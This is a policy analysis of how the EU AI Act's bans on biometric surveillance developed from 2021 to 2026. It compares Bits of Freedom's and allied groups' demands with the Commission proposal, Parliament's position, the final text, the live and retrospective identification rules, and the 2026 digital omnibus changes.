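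Most governments in the Council wanted wider exceptions than the Commission had proposed. According to heise online's *AI Regulation*, the common position of 6 December 2022 would have let police, border, immigration and asylum authorities use live identification on people who refused to identify themselves during a check or could not prove who they were. It also excluded prisons and border control areas from the definition of public space. The first change would affect migrants most, because people without papers are often migrants, though identifying one person in front of an officer is much less intrusive than scanning everyone in a square. The narrower definition of public space would lift the ban in the places where border guards meet migrants.

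Governments did not all agree on biometrics. Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU's AI Act, biometrics use* described Germany as closer to Parliament's negotiators, though with some nuances.

In March 2023, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS 2023) gave the clearest reply to the case for exceptions. It objected that in public space the police must process the faces of countless people to identify a few, and that no safeguards can sufficiently compensate for this. It did not object to facial recognition as such, and acknowledged that some uses were successful. Patrick Breyer (2023) made a weaker argument that June, when he denied that live facial recognition had ever prevented a terrorist attack. Even if he is right, this proves little as long as few European police forces have used it.

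### Parliament's position of June 2023

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its position with 499 votes in favour. EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) lists five biometric bans:

- live identification in public space, without exceptions;
- retrospective identification, except by police with a judge's authorisation;
- sorting people biometrically by sensitive characteristics such as skin colour or gender;
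- emotion recognition by police, border authorities, employers and educational institutions;
- scraping images to build or expand facial recognition databases.

Parliament classed the remaining uses of biometric identification, categorisation and emotion recognition as high-risk. The campaign had won its central demand on live identification and the ban on scraping that Bits of Freedom had sought in 2021. Shortly before the vote, the European People's Party, the largest centre-right group, tried and failed to weaken the ban on facial recognition. The separate votes on biometrics passed with majorities of 38 to 94 votes in a parliament of 705 members.

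Parliament's version would still have let police search stored footage, the subject of the November speech, with a judge's approval, which disappointed EDRi. Requiring approval would have made it harder to search through a protester's past, but it would not have removed the cameras or the databases. EDRi also wrote that forensic uses could continue under the bans. Identifying a suspect from a still is ordinarily a forensic use, so it is unclear how much of CATCH even this version would have stopped.

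EDRi found it incoherent to ban emotion recognition in some sectors because it lacks a scientific basis but allow it in others. A proposal to ban automated detection of suspicious behaviour in public, which France was planning to use at the 2024 Olympics, failed by 27 votes. Parliament also rejected proposals against using AI to push migrants back at borders. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Historic vote in the European Parliament*, Caterina Rodelli of Access Now complained that the EU was protecting people from surveillance unless they were migrants. Her complaint is somewhat too sweeping, because the ban on emotion recognition covered border authorities, although Parliament had adopted no ban aimed specifically at migration.

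### The demands on police, migration and national security

Bits of Freedom and more than a hundred other organisations and academics took up these omissions in September 2023, in a statement published as Amnesty International's *EU policymakers*. By then Parliament and the Council were negotiating, and the statement told them which version of each provision to keep. On migration, the signatories wanted the law to:

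- forbid individual risk assessments and profiles based on personal and sensitive data;
- forbid predictive systems that authorities use to intercept people or prevent migration;
- extend the ban on biometric identification to border areas and the surroundings of migration detention centres;
- class other migration forecasts, hand-held biometric scanners, and drones and thermal cameras at borders as high-risk;
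- apply the Act to the EU's large migration and border databases, which the draft largely exempted.

The signatories wanted to ban forecasts of arrivals only when governments use them to close borders, since the same forecasts can help prepare beds. They also wanted to stop European companies from exporting systems that the EU had banned.

They asked for a ban on predictive policing systems that target individuals, groups or places. They also wanted police and migration authorities to register high-risk systems in the same public database as everyone else, but the Council wanted to exempt them. Criminals might learn something about police methods from public registration, but without it people have little chance of discovering that a system has affected them.

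The Council also wanted to exempt AI that governments develop or use for national security. It had a legal argument, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The signatories objected to a blanket exemption. It would depend on the purpose a government stated, so a tool prohibited for the police could remain available to a security service. Bits of Freedom's worry about elastic definitions of terrorism applies to national security too.

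### The trilogue

The negotiations began almost immediately after the June vote. Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues* used leaked Council documents to track the talks. Governments were prepared to make some concessions on emotion recognition, but one option was to ban it only at work and in education. Police and border authorities could then have kept using a technology that Parliament wanted to bar them from using, although the people they question are hardly freer to refuse it than employees or students.

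On 28 November, Bits of Freedom and other organisations appealed to the governments in a letter, ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023). They repeated the demand for a full ban on remote biometric identification in public space. They timed the letter to arrive before the decisive round of talks, due to start on 6 December, but by then the governments had held their position for a year.

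The deal that negotiators reached on 8 December 2023 let the police use remote biometric identification in public space under certain conditions, so Parliament had given up its full ban on live identification. At the meeting in November 2022, several MEPs had promised not to accept a deal without a ban on biometric mass surveillance. They could point out that the deal contained a ban, though not the one the campaign had asked for. Mher Hakobyan of Amnesty International said that the three institutions had in effect approved "dystopian digital surveillance".

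The text continued to change after the deal. According to Biometric Update's *EU lawmaker*, the liberal MEP Svenja Hahn objected that police would be able to use retrospective facial recognition without a court's approval. Patrick Breyer added in *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe* that the limit to serious crimes had also been removed. Hahn had warned at the November meeting that governments wanted these tools for what they called good causes.

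Bits of Freedom gave a more positive account of the year in its annual report for 2023. It wrote that it had organised meetings with policymakers in The Hague and Brussels, spoken at public events and written in newspapers about the Dutch government's failures with algorithms. It had also written to Dutch MPs about the police's rules for facial recognition, which it said the police had drawn up themselves because there was no legal basis. It claimed that, partly because of this work and its cooperation with others, the deal contained stronger bans, including on biometric identification in public space, and people would be safe from predictive policing aimed at individuals.

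The final text did contain more bans than the Commission's proposal, but its ban on live identification was weaker than in Parliament's position, and the annual report does not mention the exceptions. It is impossible to measure how much Bits of Freedom itself contributed, because it worked through coalitions and the final negotiations were secret.

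## 2024 to 2026: what the adopted law bans and how Bits of Freedom judged it

The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024, and the bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. The legal scholars Anne Meuwese and Wolswinkel had predicted in 2021 that the Commission's proposal would become law with different definitions and wording but with its main structure intact. They were right about Article 5, which grew from four bans to eight and kept the exceptions to the ban on live identification.

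The table compares the demands with the proposal and the result. The demands in the first six rows come from Bits of Freedom's own 2021 papers, and the rest come from the coalition statements it signed in 2021 and 2023. The last column follows Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act that marks the changes made in 2026.

| Subject | Demand | April 2021 proposal | Text adopted in 2024 |
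|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and exploitation | Ban without a harm condition | Ban if physical or psychological harm is at least likely | Ban if significant harm of any kind is at least reasonably likely |
| Social scoring | Ban for authorities and companies, whatever the consequences | Ban for authorities, if the score leads to unjustified treatment or to disadvantages in an unrelated setting | Similar conditions, but for companies too |
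| Live identification by police | Ban without exceptions | Ban with three exceptions | Ban with three exceptions and more safeguards |
| Retrospective identification | Ban | High-risk | High-risk; police need approval for some searches |
| Identification by companies | Ban in public space | High-risk; the GDPR applies | High-risk; the GDPR applies |
| Scraping of facial images | Ban | No rule | Ban on untargeted scraping to build or expand face databases |
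| Emotion recognition | Ban | Mostly a duty to notify people | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting people by sensitive traits | Ban | Mostly a duty to notify people | Ban on inferring race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with an exemption for some work on datasets and by police |
| Crime prediction | Ban for individuals, groups and places | High-risk | Ban for individuals, if based solely on profiling or personality |
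| Migration | Ban on profiling and on forecasts used to stop people | Some uses high-risk | No specific ban |
| National security | No blanket exemption | Exemption for military uses only | Exemption for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |

### Changes in the wording

Legislators kept the harm condition that Bits of Freedom had criticized, but changed it so that financial loss can count as harm and the harm must be significant. The ban would probably not cover an app that talks a lonely pensioner into a cheap subscription, but it might cover one that costs him his savings. An app can be banned for having this effect, without proof that the company intended it.

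The social scoring ban now covers companies, as Bits of Freedom had asked, but its remaining conditions leave room for ordinary credit scoring. The ban also does not resolve the objection Bits of Freedom raised in August 2021, that scoring people's trustworthiness has no place in "an open and free society", whatever happens to them afterwards.

Bits of Freedom also got the change it wanted to the definition of remote identification. The final version drops the "prior knowledge" wording and covers systems that identify people "without their active involvement", so police cannot use a tip about a suspect to avoid the ban. But the Act still sets no maximum delay for "real-time" identification, and it defines public space as a physical place, which leaves out the internet.

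The scraping ban partly makes up for that last omission. It forbids AI systems that build or expand face databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or from security cameras. It does not mention searching an existing database.

The law bans the police from using software that predicts, based "solely" on a profile or personality traits, whether somebody will commit a crime. The ban may not apply if the software also uses other information, and it does not cover predictions about neighbourhoods. Bits of Freedom's annual report for 2023 was therefore too optimistic about this ban.

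### The exceptions for live identification

Police may use live identification in public space only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- a targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or a search for missing persons;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is either present or foreseeable;
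- finding or identifying a person suspected of an offence listed in Annex II that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

Annex II lists 16 offences, including terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery. The proposal had used a list of 32 and a threshold of three years, so the exception for suspects became considerably narrower. "Foreseeable" is the loosest word in the exceptions, since a government can foresee an attack for months. Bits of Freedom had worried in 2020 about how broadly governments would define terrorism, and this wording does little to address that concern.

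The exceptions apply only in member states that pass a law allowing them, which may be stricter than the Act but not looser. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, although in an emergency they can register it later. For each use they need prior approval from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The approval must limit the period, the area and the people sought. In an urgent case the police can start without approval, but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete all data and results.

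The police must also notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority (the regulator that enforces the Act) of each use. The Commission has to publish annual figures.

### One suspect, two searches

Suppose the police have a photograph of a man suspected of armed robbery and expect him to pass through a railway station. They want to connect the station's cameras to software that compares every traveller's face with the photograph.

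This is live identification in a public space, so Article 5 applies. The police may do it only if the country has passed a law permitting such searches. Armed robbery is listed in Annex II, so under such a law they can ask a judge to approve a search of this station for, say, one evening. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based only on the software's match, so somebody has to check that it is the right man. If he were suspected of picking pockets, the judge would have to refuse, because ordinary theft is not in Annex II.

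Nobody spots him that evening. The next day the police run the same photograph through the station's recordings. The cameras, software and travellers are the same, but Article 5 no longer applies. The search now falls under Article 26(10), which covers retrospective identification with high-risk systems. That article has no list of serious offences, so the police could use it to search for a pickpocket. Because they are looking for a known suspect, they need approval from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decision a court can review. They must request it beforehand or within 48 hours. The search must be strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, and the police must record it in the police file.

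If the police have only an image of an unknown robber and want a name, Article 26(10) requires no approval for this first identification of a potential suspect, as long as it is based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Most CATCH searches by the Dutch police are probably of this kind. Biometric Update reported that the MEP Svenja Hahn complained about missing court approval, and her complaint still holds for these searches.

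In its 2022 speech, Bits of Freedom worried most about police searches that reconstruct an arrested protester's past. Article 26(10) offers some protection against them. Police may not use retrospective identification in an untargeted way without any link to a crime, a criminal case, a threat of a crime or a missing person. Identifying every demonstration the protester attended last month would be hard to justify as strictly necessary for investigating one offence. An unlawful search might still go unnoticed, since the regulators see the police file only if they ask for it.

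### Reactions to the deal and the adopted text

Bits of Freedom published its first reaction on 9 December 2023, the day after negotiators reached the deal, under a title that translates as "The AI Act is here, but we are sceptical". The same day, EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023) acknowledged that campaigners had won some protections but said it was too soon to celebrate. Austin has no known statement on the deal or the adoption.

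The fullest assessment that Bits of Freedom signed is AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint assessment dated 3 April 2024. Benaissa is one of its eleven named contributors. The coalition called the partial bans an important signal that the EU was willing to draw red lines. But it argued that the loopholes could have the opposite effect from a ban by suggesting that some biometric mass surveillance is legitimate.

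The coalition also took credit for two changes outside Article 5. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems, and they must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using them. But police and migration authorities register in a non-public section of the database. Authorities must list the risks they find, but the coalition noted that no rule explicitly requires them to decide whether those risks are acceptable, or to prevent them. People gained a right to complain to a regulator and a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The coalition had wanted public interest organisations to have the right to complain too, but the Act does not provide for that.

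On migration, AlgorithmWatch and the other organisations found that none of the bans had any meaningful effect. The EU's large migration databases do not have to comply with the Act until 2030. The organisations also objected that a government could invoke national security to introduce biometric mass surveillance without any of the Act's safeguards. This is right for a system used exclusively for national security, but if the police also use it for ordinary investigations, the Act applies to that use.

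Some of the criticism goes too far. The assessment describes the ban on biometric categorisation as limited to workplaces and schools, but only the emotion recognition ban has that limit. It also warns that the rule on stored footage may set a lower threshold than existing data protection law, but Article 26(10) leaves that law in place, including the requirement that police process biometric data only when strictly necessary. The danger is that, in practice, police may treat the Act's minimum as all they have to meet.

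The lead MEPs assured their colleagues that the compromise ruled out biometric mass surveillance, according to Reclaim Your Face's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*. The campaign answered that the Act would leave most such practices legal and, for the first time in the EU, set conditions for using them. The two sides used the term "biometric mass surveillance" differently. The campaign's definition includes recording by companies and searches of stored footage. If the term covers only unrestricted live scanning of crowds by police, the MEPs had a good case.

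Lawmakers also cited the safeguards they had added for retrospective searches. The coalition considered these easy to circumvent and rejected the common argument that the delay before such a search reduces the harm.

Some partners were less disappointed than others. ARTICLE 19 welcomed the bans on predictive policing, social scoring and covert manipulation, but criticised gaps in the rules on emotion recognition and live identification. EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024) called the biometric bans "disappointingly full of holes" but pointed to new opportunities to oppose surveillance. The scholar Zulehner's more hopeful view of the Act depends on the high-risk rules, which the EU has since postponed.

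### The bans since February 2025

The Commission published its guidelines on Article 5 on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding, that each case needs its own assessment, and that versions in all EU languages followed only on 29 July. Member states did not need to have rules on fines until August, so the bans had little force for the first six months.

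In August 2025, Bits of Freedom wrote in *Halfway through the Implementation of the AI Regulation?* that predictive policing, social scoring and biometric identification in public space were now prohibited, "at least in principle", with more exceptions than it would have liked. Its tone was much milder than in 2021, when it denied that the proposed bans were bans at all. The summary overstates the ban on biometric identification, since the Act does not prohibit retrospective identification or identification by companies.

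The review names the Dutch Data Protection Authority and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) among the Dutch supervisors. In December 2025 the institute published *Overzicht van grondrechtenbescherming in de AI-verordening*, a guide for regulators and policymakers, which stresses that AI can affect almost every fundamental right. The institute's powers under the Act are modest. It can request documents about an AI system, but since 2026 it has to do so through the market surveillance authority.

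In Hungary, the AI Act's limits on using facial recognition against Pride marchers depend heavily on when the police run the search. In March 2025 the Hungarian parliament restricted Pride marches and allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, who can be fined for attending. Scanning the marchers live to fine them would break Article 5, because the offence is far below the four-year threshold. If the police identify them from recordings afterwards, Article 5 does not apply. Article 26(10) might not require a judge's approval either, since a picture of somebody at a banned march is an objective fact directly linked to the offence. Data protection law and the right to demonstrate would still be obstacles. But this is close to what Bits of Freedom warned of in 2022, when it said that a ban limited to live identification would leave protesters exposed.

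Other governments have been extending police powers too. *KI für alle* (Jennissen, 2026), an article in a German civil liberties journal, described a wave of federal and state laws that would let police use AI to monitor public space and turn the internet into a police database. In August 2026, *Fedpol setzt ab 2027 auf Gesichtserkennung* (Silini, 2026) reported that Italy had recently allowed facial recognition. These developments fit Bits of Freedom's 2021 prediction that the exceptions would encourage surveillance infrastructure, but they do not prove it, because governments might have wanted the same powers without the AI Act. Since the exceptions need national laws, the dispute has moved to national parliaments.

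Austin's 2026 call for police restraint bears on the same problem, although it did not concern the Act itself. Under Article 26(10), the police are the first to decide whether a search counts as an initial identification, which needs no approval. A force that interprets that term broadly could avoid most outside scrutiny. The crime prediction system she criticised might also remain legal under Article 5, depending on whether it assesses people or places and what data it uses.

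### The digital omnibus on AI

In its August 2025 review, Bits of Freedom joined EDRi in urging the Commission to keep to the Act's timetable. The Commission had confirmed in July that there would be no delay, but in November it proposed one as part of the digital omnibus on AI, a regulation to simplify the Act.

Bits of Freedom responded in March 2026 with *De Digitale Omnibussen zwakken fundamentele Europese rechten af*, a paper that Benaissa signed with Anouk Ruhaak of the foundation Data Bescherming Nederland. The paper asks the Dutch government to reject this proposal and a parallel one on data protection. Most of it concerns the GDPR, including a plan to make it easier to train AI on sensitive data, which could include biometric data. It makes two objections on the AI Act and does not discuss Article 5.

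A provider that considers its system harmless can escape the high-risk requirements even if the system is on the high-risk list, but it must enter the system in the EU database. The Commission wanted to drop that duty. Bits of Freedom objected that this would give providers too much freedom and make their systems harder to check. It also objected to the delay, because sellers of dangerous systems would face fines later. It asked why the EU was turning a new law into a paper tiger by postponing its enforcement.

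The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It kept the registration duty but reduced the information that providers must supply, so Bits of Freedom got most of what it wanted on registration. Bits of Freedom lost on the timetable, because the law moved the start date of the requirements for systems on the high-risk list, including biometric identification, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the requirements will apply from 2 August 2028.

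The European Union justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. That is a reasonable argument for companies that have to test and document a product, but a poor one for Article 26(10), which the delay also covers, because a judge can approve or refuse a search of station footage without a technical standard. Because of the delay, only data protection law and national law apply to the second search in the station until December 2027. Existing systems also have a grace period as long as their design does not change significantly, so some police software may remain outside the rule for longer.

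The omnibus left the biometric bans and their exceptions unchanged, but added two bans to Article 5. One covers AI that produces realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks these bans by offering a system intended to produce such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks them only by deliberately making the material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

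Neither new ban requires proof of significant harm. The regulation treats the images as abuse, whatever happens to the victim afterwards. In 2021, Bits of Freedom asked for the same approach to manipulation, but the Commission refused, citing legal certainty for businesses. The new bans provide that certainty by defining the forbidden material precisely, which would be harder for manipulation. They also show that legislators can extend Article 5, which the Act requires the Commission to keep under review.

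In early December 2026, Bits of Freedom's home page carried a campaign to ban *gluurbrillen*, or "spy glasses". Article 5 is of little use against the people who wear them, because the Act's duties on users do not apply to individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes.
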